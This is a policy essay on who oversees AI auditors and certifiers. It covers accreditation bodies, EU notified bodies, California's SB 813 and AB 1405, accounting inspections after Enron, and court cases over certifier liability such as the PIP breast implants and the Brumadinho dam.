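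That seems harsh for an investigation that revealed so much to the public. It also shows a weakness in using the lowest grade, since a company that reviewed itself with its own model would get 0 too. As the proposal notes, a 1 for party and a 1 for evidence may not be equally bad. Auditors should therefore publish all three grades. A hospital that saw "2, 0, 2" on the ranking tool's certificate would know that the certifier had used the same language model as the tool, and could ask the certifier to repeat the tests with a different model.

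## Who checks the certifiers?

Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat tests all need an organisation to run them, and that organisation can be careless or lenient too. An accreditation body may already oversee the certifier of the ranking tool's vendor, with foreign accreditation bodies checking it in turn. The hospital has to decide how much these extra layers of oversight are worth.

### What an accreditor examines

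An accreditor audits the certifier much as the certifier audits the vendor. Its assessors read the certifier's procedures, visit its office, check the auditors' qualifications and review a sample of client files. They can spot some problems without knowing anything about AI, such as a file that records six days for an audit that should have taken 12.

Assessors also witness audits, which means they accompany the certifier's team to a client and watch without taking part. They can see whether an auditor asks why the bias check includes no nurses. But the auditors know that someone is watching, as they will under Medicare's new hospital inspections. The assessors also don't repeat the audit, so a fault that the whole team overlooks won't appear in the file.

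Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation lasts at most five years, and the accreditor must assess the certifier at least every two years. If a certifier doesn't fix its problems, the accreditor can narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation, and must publish that decision. Clients of a certifier that loses its accreditation normally have six months to move to another certifier.

Accreditors are reluctant to use their strongest penalty because it also harms those clients of the certifier that did nothing wrong. For example, in 2016 the US Department of Education stopped recognising ACICS, a college accreditor that had approved a chain of colleges until the chain collapsed. About 240 other colleges then had to look for a new accreditor. The department restored ACICS's recognition in 2018 and ended it again in 2022.

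The certifier also pays its accreditor, and in some countries, including the United States, it can choose between several that compete with each other. This competition tempts accreditors to win customers by being lenient. EU law removes most of that temptation by forbidding national accreditors to compete with each other.

### Accreditors for AI

Several accreditors now accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and some began before the rules for certifiers were complete. The Singapore Accreditation Council's programme began on 17 February 2025, five months before ISO published those rules as ISO/IEC 42006 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then moved that certifier to the final version (IAF, 2025). In Britain, UKAS has finished its pilot programme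 and is still accepting applications, according to its *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance*. BSI (2026) announced in March that it held accreditation from the British, Dutch and American accreditors.

None of these programmes covers tests of an AI system such as the ranking tool. There seems to be no public record of an accreditor suspending a certifier over its AI work, but the programmes are so new that this is weak evidence of how strict they are.

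ANAB, an American accreditor, has a practice worth copying. It publishes the names of certifiers that have applied for accreditation, invites comments on them, and promises to answer those that arrive within 30 days of the application. A former employee who knows that a certifier skips its site visits can object before ANAB decides.

### How accreditors evaluate one another

Accreditors check each other through peer evaluation. Every four years, more than ten evaluators from several countries spend at least a week on site with UKAS, Britain's accreditor, according to its *International recognition and the global accreditation network*. The last evaluation ended in November 2024 and the next is due in November 2028. UKAS accredited its first certifier for the AI standard in January 2026, so nearly three years could pass before a scheduled evaluation covers this work. Evaluators can come earlier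 if an accreditor wants to extend its recognition to a new field, as they did in January 2026 for biobanking.

IAF and ILAC's *IAF-ILAC Multilateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2025) sets the rules for these evaluations. Evaluators can't have worked for the accreditor or advised it in the previous three years, and the same person should not lead two full evaluations of it in a row. The organisers have to plan according to risk, and warning signs include a sudden rise in the number of certifiers accredited, high staff turnover, few technical staff per certifier and an open complaint. A rush of applications for AI accreditation could produce at least two of these signs.

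The rules also give ambitious evaluators a reason not to upset the accreditors they evaluate. A trainee needs positive feedback from the accreditor that the team has just evaluated to become a full team member, and a member needs it to become a deputy leader or leader. This feedback helps to weed out rude or incompetent evaluators, but the organisers could collect it without making promotion depend on it.

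Every accreditor must lend staff to evaluate other accreditors, so an evaluator may be judging an organisation that will help to judge the evaluator's own employer next year. Accreditors share an interest in expelling a lenient member, because its leniency makes everyone's certificates less valuable. But a public expulsion would embarrass all of them, so they may prefer to deal with the problem quietly.

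Regional groups of accreditors are evaluated too. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* scheduled an evaluation of the European group for July 2026. Global ACI is at the top. According to IAF (2026), Global ACI's single recognition agreement takes over the fields covered by the older agreements of IAF and its sister body for laboratories. So far, the merger has simplified names and paperwork more than it has tightened the checks. Australia's accreditor, NATA, wrote to regulators in April to explain the change and how to refer to the new agreement in their rules (*Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation*, 2026). ANAB tells certifiers that they don't need to do anything for now.

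### Europe's notified bodies

Governments supervise the notified bodies that assess AI under EU law. The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates notified bodies and monitors them. A member state can leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditor. The authority may not sell certification or consulting, and the officials who assess an applicant can't also decide whether to designate it.

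A notified body must be independent of the developer whose system it assesses, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not have helped design the system, and it must not offer consulting that would compromise its judgement. It must employ enough experts to judge the work of any outside specialists it hires, and it remains responsible for what its subcontractors do.

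Other governments and the Commission can object before a designation takes effect. They have two weeks if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it has proved its competence in some other way. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the designation is justified.

Suppose a notified body certifies a face-recognition system that the developer hardly tested on people with dark skin. A notifying authority with good reason to doubt the notified body must investigate, hear the body's side, and restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation if the failure is serious enough. The authority must also identify which certificates the body should not have issued and have them suspended or withdrawn. If the body loses its designation, its sound certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided a national authority confirms that the system is safe and another notified body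 takes over. This makes a severe penalty easier to use, because careful developers don't lose their certificates immediately.

A national authority might still protect a local notified body, which earns fees from developers all over Europe. Article 37 of the Act therefore lets the Commission investigate the body's competence and ask the country to act. If the country refuses, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation. A separate article requires notified bodies to tell each other which certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so a developer can't hide a refusal from the next body it tries, whereas the ranking tool's vendor could in a voluntary scheme. The public still doesn't see the refusals.

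On paper, the AI Act's system for overseeing notified bodies is stronger than peer evaluation, because the Commission can overrule a reluctant government. It is weaker than the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, under which experts from the Commission and other countries join the assessment of each applicant. Under the AI Act's ordinary procedure, other governments mainly see documents. Nobody can yet tell how the system works in practice, because so few bodies have been designated under it.

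### California designates auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) links them to the Illinois law that requires audits of frontier developers. California has regulated the auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them.

SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish the application requirements and the criteria for judging applicants by 1 January 2028, but there is no deadline for the first designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

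The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These have to consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence

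An IVO can charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass. The vendor of the ranking tool can still hire a more lenient IVO next year, though, and fear of losing future fees was the certifier's main reason for leniency.

No company has to hire an IVO, although a court may consider an audit as evidence. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It can remove trade secrets and other sensitive information, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require it to report how many systems it examined, how many failed, or which ones caused harm after passing. A hospital could look up which auditors the state considers competent, but not whether any of them ever refuses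 to certify a client's system. The agency could probably ask for these numbers in its application requirements, and they would be more useful than another description of methods.

### A registry for everyone else

AB 1405 covers ordinary auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls or processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition probably excludes voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 audits and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is moving. It probably does cover a check of whether a frontier developer follows its own published safety framework, because California law requires large developers to comply with theirs.

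Registering mostly means disclosing information. The auditor lists the laws it audits under and any accreditations it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and submits its standard procedure with the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Registration requires no exam or minimum experience, but the people on each audit must together have the necessary skills.

The rules for the audit itself are stricter. The report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. This requirement is valuable, given METR's experience with dropped checks and redactions. Where appropriate, the auditor must also suggest ways to fix each deficiency, which the ISO rules for certifiers forbid as consulting. The advice helps the vendor, but next year the same auditor may have to judge whether its own suggestion worked. AB 1405 bars auditors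 from evaluating systems or controls that they materially designed, but a suggestion may not count as design.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps these complaints for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. It can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The best complaints will probably come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. The audit report goes to the audited company, which the law doesn't require to publish it, so a rejected nurse would have no report on which to base a complaint.

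The state treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting the law's rules on independence and on the contents of reports. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. A good argument for this exemption is that accountants already have detailed ethical rules and can lose their licences. But those rules developed around financial statements, and the large accounting firms were cautious about judging algorithms in their audits under Europe's Digital Services Act.

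Legislators also weakened the limits on changing jobs. Earlier drafts barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law keeps this rule only for people whose old job gave them a material role in the matter under audit.

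Running the registry could be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would drive out small nonprofits. The law allows lower fees, but taxpayers would then have to make up the difference.

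### Why industry groups objected

Legislators had already removed audit requirements from at least four other AI bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. It quotes an earlier letter in which four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to have professional credentials and face legal consequences for misconduct.

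TechNet opposed SB 813, which proposed a way to qualify auditors, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. The Chamber argued that no seven-member commission could have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. This was a fair criticism of the proposed state commission, which legislators dropped in August. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes with different rules, and that companies might face conflicting requirements.

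The Business Software Alliance still opposed the amended bill. It argued that the state should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit, and only then regulate the auditors. It also objected that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. For high-risk AI, it prefers that companies run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments.

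The agency can answer the complaint about qualifications, the stronger of these, by writing demanding criteria. The argument about timing is weaker because waiting for demand could keep qualified auditors scarce indefinitely, as with Europe's hiring tools, and because designating auditors costs companies less than an audit mandate would.

Other governments may act next. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, which the Assembly committee describes, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and a federal centre to publish summaries of the findings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit." Virginia is more cautious. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The study would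 look at licensing only if it recommended such a framework. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Britain starts with the auditors' skills

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) begins with individual auditors. It plans a group of experts and professional bodies that will draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI auditors need. Professional certification or registration could follow. The government thought it was too early to rely on accrediting assurance firms because the standards for accrediting them were not ready. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

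Private certifiers have begun to offer their own credentials. PECB (2026), which certifies professionals, announced in August that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who set up or audit AI management systems.

A credential belongs to the auditor, who can lose it even if her employer survives a scandal. That gives her a personal reason to resist a manager who wants to please the vendor. But an exam and a code of ethics can't show whether a qualified auditor forgot about the nurses in a particular audit, so someone also has to examine finished audits.

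### What changed after Enron

Accounting has dealt with this problem the longest. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Transparency Coalition correctly cites Andersen's collapse as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, but the risk to its reputation had not made Andersen careful enough.

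Accounting firms had also been checking each other through the profession's peer review system, in which one large firm examined another's quality controls every three years. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report around the time of Enron's bankruptcy. Accreditation relies on a similar arrangement today, but with evaluators from several organisations instead of one.

In 2002 Congress replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors pick individual audits, mostly those they consider risky, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for the board, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. The board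 publishes a report on each firm that describes the deficient audits without naming the clients. Criticism of a firm's general quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

The PCAOB's staff reported that 39% of the audits inspected in 2024 had a serious deficiency, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample.

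After more than 20 years of inspections, 39% sounds like failure. But the rate can rise because audits got worse or because inspectors became stricter, so it is a poor measure of whether inspection works. Comparing auditors with and without inspections is more informative:

- Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) used the fact that some countries kept the inspectors out. Foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.
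- *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under the inspection regime, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.
- Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff found in *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017) that foreign auditors gained clients after the PCAOB published its inspection reports on them.

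None of these studies assigned inspections at random, but their results are consistent. The last result is especially useful for AI because it suggests that some clients will pay for an auditor that outsiders have examined.

Inspectors can be corrupted as well. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, so it could tidy up the files for those audits in advance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Inspectors can also lose political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision.

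The four systems compare roughly like this:

| | Who supervises | Who pays the supervisor | Checks finished audits? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Mostly the certifiers | Yes, in a sample of files | Status, scope and suspensions |
| EU AI Act | A national authority, with the Commission above it | Varies by country | It can demand the files | The list of notified bodies and what they may assess |
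| California's IVOs | A state agency | The law doesn't specify | The law doesn't require it | Designation criteria; IVOs' annual reports go to the legislature |
| PCAOB | A board outside the profession | Listed companies and brokers | Yes, mostly risky ones | Deficiencies at each firm, without client names |

California's agency could work more like the PCAOB by inspecting a few of each IVO's finished audits every year and publishing its findings. AB 1405 already requires registered auditors to keep the necessary records for ten years.

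### Ending the regress

The hospital can still ask who checks the PCAOB, and then who checks the SEC. If every checker needs another one above it, the chain never ends, and in practice even an endless chain wouldn't help much.

Suppose the ranking tool's certificate is false. The accreditor reviews 5% of the certifier's files and recognises half of the false certificates it sees, so it has a 2.5% chance of finding this one. Peer evaluators then review 5% of the accreditor's file reviews and are equally good at spotting mistakes. They can help only if the accreditor looked at this file and missed the fault, which adds 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 0.06 percentage points. Each further layer adds a fortieth of what the previous one did:

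0.025 + 0.025² + 0.025³ + … = 0.025 / (1 − 0.025) ≈ 0.0256

An infinite chain of checkers therefore finds the false certificate 2.56% of the time, hardly more often than the accreditor alone, because each new layer examines less paperwork than the one before and none re-examines the tool.

Suppose instead that three organisations examine the tool directly. A second certifier repeats the tests on a random sample of certified tools, a hospital runs the name swap on its own applications, and a state inspector does the same for a few products a year. If each has a 10% chance of exposing the false certificate and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This exceeds the 15% chance of discovery above which honesty pays for the certifier worth $4 million, which stood to gain $600,000 from leniency. With the infinite chain, the chance of discovery stays far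 below 15%.

| Who looks | Chance of exposing one false certificate |
|---|---|
| Accreditor only | 2.5% |
| Accreditor and an endless chain above it | 2.56% |
| Three independent checks of the tool | 27% |
| Ten independent checks of the tool | 65% |

Accreditation is still good at finding certifiers that are careless with everyone. If a certifier issues 100 false certificates, an accreditor with a 2.5% chance of catching each has a 92% chance of catching at least one. But the accreditor will probably miss a careful certifier that issues a false certificate to one important client, and Enron was one of Andersen's most important clients.

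If the hospital finds that a foreign diploma ruins a nurse's ranking and tells only the vendor, other hospitals keep relying on the certificate and the certifier loses nothing. Publishing the result with the test cases lets another hospital repeat the test. The chain of checkers can then stop, because a doubter doesn't have to trust the first hospital, its auditor or anyone above them.

Whoever supervises the auditors can also test them with cases that have a known answer. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) shows that an employer can keep a supervisor honest by secretly asking workers to shirk now and then, and rewarding the supervisor for reporting it. California's agency could build a ranking tool that marks down foreign diplomas, have an ordinary-looking company submit it to several auditors, and later publish the tool along with their verdicts. People could judge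 the auditors without special expertise, since it would be clear that the tool should have failed. This would work for product tests, but faking a whole company for a management-system audit would be much harder.

Checks have to be independent in more than name. If all three organisations use the same retired test cases, and those cases contain no foreign diplomas, all three will miss the fault. BSI's three accreditations are valuable, but they are closer to one check than to three because the accreditors apply the same international standards.

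More checkers also cause more false alarms. If three checkers each wrongly fail a sound tool 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails it is about 14%. A bad result should therefore require the certifier to publish a response by a fixed date, but shouldn't automatically cancel the certificate.

The other problem is that each hospital would prefer to leave the testing to another. Buyers could solve this by adding a small testing fee to their contracts and sharing the results, or the scheme could pay a reward for each confirmed fault. Swapping the names on 300 old applications is cheap enough for either approach to fund.

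Frontier developers are harder to check this way, because outsiders can't rerun an experiment on an unreleased model. A second evaluation group could get the same access as METR, employees could report false statements to a public authority, and that authority could inspect the original records. All three would see the evidence itself, unlike another committee reviewing METR's procedures.

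## Can a certifier be made to answer in court?

Suppose all these checks fail, and a nurse with a foreign diploma loses an interview because the ranking tool's certificate is false. Years later, she finds out. She can complain to the accreditor, which may suspend the certifier but won't pay her anything. To get compensation, she has to sue, and the certifier is hard to sue because its contract is with the vendor, not with her.

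### Routes for someone without a contract

The vendor can sue the certifier for doing the job badly. The nurse has to find another legal basis:

| Legal route | What the claimant must show | Problem for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The certifier broke a promise that protected her | It promised her nothing |
| Negligent misrepresentation | She relied on a careless statement and lost by it | She never saw the certificate |
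| Negligence, or breach of a law meant to protect her | The certifier owed her a duty of care, neglected it and so caused her loss | Courts disagree about whether the duty exists |
| Product liability | A defective product injured her or damaged her property | The certifier didn't make the tool, and a lost interview is a different kind of harm |
| State liability | Someone exercising public authority did the examination | A private firm did it |

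A claim for misrepresentation is more useful to buyers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes. A hospital that bought the ranking tool because of its certificate could make the same argument.

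The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. As Langenbucher explains in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), AI vendors will count as manufacturers under it but certifiers won't. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive on fault-based liability for AI, which would not have covered certifiers either.

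State liability depends on what the certifier was doing. Germany's TÜV inspection companies exercise public authority when they check whether a car is roadworthy, so claims go to the state, but they act as private contractors when they certify products. Under the AI Act, a public authority examines some face-recognition systems for the police, so a person harmed by one might have a claim against the state, though Langenbucher notes that such claims rarely succeed.

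That leaves negligence as the nurse's most realistic claim against the certifier. She would have to show that a careful examination would have found the fault, that the vendor would then have fixed it, and that she would have got the interview. A discrimination claim against the hospital or the vendor would probably be easier, and people tend to sue the certifier when nobody else can pay.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

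Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received its implants.

EU law required an outside assessment, and PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality management system, examine the design of the implants and carry out surveillance after they went on sale. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. The auditors never tested a finished implant or checked PIP's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt.

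Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. According to Brick Court Chambers, she argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. An auditor can make this check without a laboratory. For example, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only ten tonnes of the approved kind, the auditor should ask where the rest came from.

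Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required. The EU court answered in February 2017, in case C-219/15:

- The notified body's role is meant to protect the people who use the devices, as Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, point out.
- It has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.
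- It must act with due diligence, and if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to ensure compliance (Bristows summarises this part of the ruling).
- National law decides whether a patient can claim damages. It may not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

The ruling gives some weight to the practical limits of an audit, since nobody can check every invoice. But if a certifier has to investigate further only after it sees a warning sign, it has a reason not to look for one. A fixed minimum of checks would reduce that incentive. EU medical-device law, for example, now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

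Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't require unannounced ones, so a dishonest developer of face-recognition software could prepare for each visit as PIP did. The notified body's power to run its own tests reduces that risk.

### Liable in France but not in Germany

The EU court left the question of damages to national courts, which reached opposite results about the same certifier and the same fraud.

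| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| July 2015 | Court of appeal, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France | Overturned the Aix-en-Provence ruling |
| May 2021 | Court of appeal, Paris | Liable for negligence |

The German judges found that TÜV Rheinland had done what the directive required. In Langenbucher's account, they held that it could rely on PIP's documents and did not have to verify what was in the implants. The Toulon court had found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The later French rulings against the certifier depended on whether it had been careful enough before issuing its certificates.

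In 2020, in a case brought by a public health insurer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that patients have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have a claim in tort, depending on the facts. A claimant there would need evidence of what the certifier overlooked, which may be hard to get because the certifier and the manufacturer hold the files.

The French position seems better for AI, provided that courts ask what a careful certifier would have noticed at the time, not what came out later. If the vendor's complaints file contains 30 letters from nurses with foreign diplomas, an auditor who never opened it should not escape liability by saying that nothing looked wrong.

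### The Brumadinho dam

PIP deceived its certifier. In Brazil, prosecutors accuse the certifier's own staff of knowing about the danger.

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near the town of Brumadinho, killing 270 people. In 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had twice declared the dam stable.

A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, and at 1 the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which the waste suddenly behaves like a liquid, while experts consulted by Vale had recommended at least 1.3. According to the prosecutors, another consultancy had reached a similarly low figure and would not certify the dam, and Vale then relied on TÜV SÜD. In May 2018 one of TÜV SÜD's engineers wrote in an email that the dam might not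 pass, and that Vale would ask whether TÜV SÜD would sign anyway.

A vendor that looks for a lenient certifier after a refusal poses the same danger, but here the refusal concerned a structure above a canteen full of workers.

Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion, in a settlement with the Brazilian authorities. The cases against TÜV SÜD, which denies legal responsibility, have moved much more slowly:

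- In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD. A federal court later scheduled hearings to run from February 2026 to May 2027.
- In Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters, a victim's family and the town of Brumadinho sued the parent company. The court held a first hearing in September 2021, and more than a thousand other people have brought claims.

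At the end of 2025, nearly seven years after the collapse, neither set of cases had produced a final judgment. The threat of damages is a weak deterrent when they may arrive a decade later, after the people who signed have changed jobs.

The Munich case also shows how hard it is for a certifier to predict its legal liability. EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so the claimants rely on Brazilian law, which can make even indirect contributors to environmental damage liable without proof of fault. An AI certifier whose client sells in 20 countries may face claims under 20 different legal systems.

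### Should AI certifiers be strictly liable?

Under strict liability, a certifier would have to pay for harm caused by a tool it had wrongly certified, even if it had been careful. The idea comes from financial markets, where scholars call auditors and credit-rating agencies "gatekeepers" because companies need their approval to reach investors. Some of these scholars want gatekeepers to be strictly liable to investors, usually up to a cap. Courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable, and injured investors would be more willing to sue than a client that had benefited from a lenient audit.

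Lawmakers have been reluctant to make auditors strictly liable to investors. Langenbucher notes that neither the United States nor Germany did so, even after the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic objection in 1931, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Langenbucher argues that strict liability would suit AI certifiers even less. Accountants largely agree on what "materiality" means, but experts still dispute "fairness" and "explainability", and a court may settle on a meaning only after the certifier has done its work. The public is likely to read any AI certificate as approval of the whole product, even though the certifier may have seen only the data it needed to test for bias. The developer can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the certifier can. Certifiers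 that fear lawsuits may also demand precautions that cost more than they are worth.

Strict liability can also drive away honest clients. Suppose 100 vendors apply for certificates at $20,000 each, and five of them each hide a fault that no reasonable test would find. Each fault leads to $1 million in damages. The certifier can't tell which five vendors are dishonest, so it covers the $5 million by adding $50,000 to everyone's fee. If 47 of the 95 honest vendors then decide that a certificate isn't worth $70,000, the certifier has to spread the same $5 million over 53 vendors, and the extra charge rises to about $94,000. More honest vendors then leave, while the dishonest ones stay because they need the certificate most.

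Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher proposes:

- **Public methods.** Certifiers would publish their standards and testing methods, and give each client a short certificate or score that doesn't reveal its trade secrets.
- **Rules for certifiers.** Accreditation and independence requirements would follow the EU's model for notified bodies.
- **A contact inside the client.** A board committee or a similar group would deal with the certifier, as audit committees do with accountants. Its members would need to understand both AI and law, and it would protect the certifier from managers who dislike its findings.

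These measures are sensible, and publishing the methods would help the hospital immediately. But TÜV Rheinland was also a notified body, and its designation did not stop the PIP fraud. The rules have since become stricter, though nobody has yet tested them on AI.

Langenbucher's objections are also much weaker against liability for carelessness. A court doesn't need a definition of fairness to decide whether a certifier ran the 300 tests it reported, or whether it knew the sample contained no nurses and left this out of the certificate. Lawmakers could start by making certifiers liable to anyone harmed by a false or careless statement about what they examined. A certifier could protect itself by describing its work accurately, which is what buyers need anyway.

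### A shield for certified developers

California's legislators began with a different question, which was whether a certificate should protect the developer. The first version of SB 813, the bill that became the state's law on independent verification organisations, offered what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". The bill changed a great deal before it passed:

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit if someone sues |
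|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut with evidence |
| January 2026 | No shield among the listed provisions |
| Final law, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an example of what the bill's first version would have allowed. A company puts certified self-driving software into its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover damages from the developer or the company, because neither meant to kill anyone, and the bill's only penalty is that the certifier may lose its designation. The company would do best not to investigate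 its cars, since knowing more could only make its conduct look intentional.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption. The Senate's floor analysis of January 2026 did not list the presumption among the bill's provisions. The present wording came from amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

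Under the final law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, a court may consider the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law. The system doesn't have to have passed, so an injured person could also point to an audit that warned the developer. Failing to follow such a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The rule concerns lawsuits over the development, modification or use of AI, and the law doesn't address whether an injured person can sue the auditor. Courts will have to settle that under California's general law, including cases such as *Hanberry*.

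Supporters of a shield make the serious argument that, because certification under SB 813 is voluntary, protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to accept outside review and might prevent more harm than lawsuits do. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, presents the scheme as a way to combine lower legal risk with better business incentives. Fathom also hoped to become a certifier, so it stood to benefit from the demand for certification that a shield would create.

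The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, replied that courts can already take good standards into account. A developer that followed a demanding standard can use that fact to show it was careful. If the standard was poor, they saw no reason for the injured person to lose her claim.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to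 know.

These warnings suggest questions to ask before granting any shield. Did the examination cover the way the harm occurred? Did it cover people like the person harmed? Could that person still recover damages from someone? For the nurse, the answers could all be no, because the bias check included no foreign diplomas, the shield would protect the vendor, and she might have no claim against the certifier.

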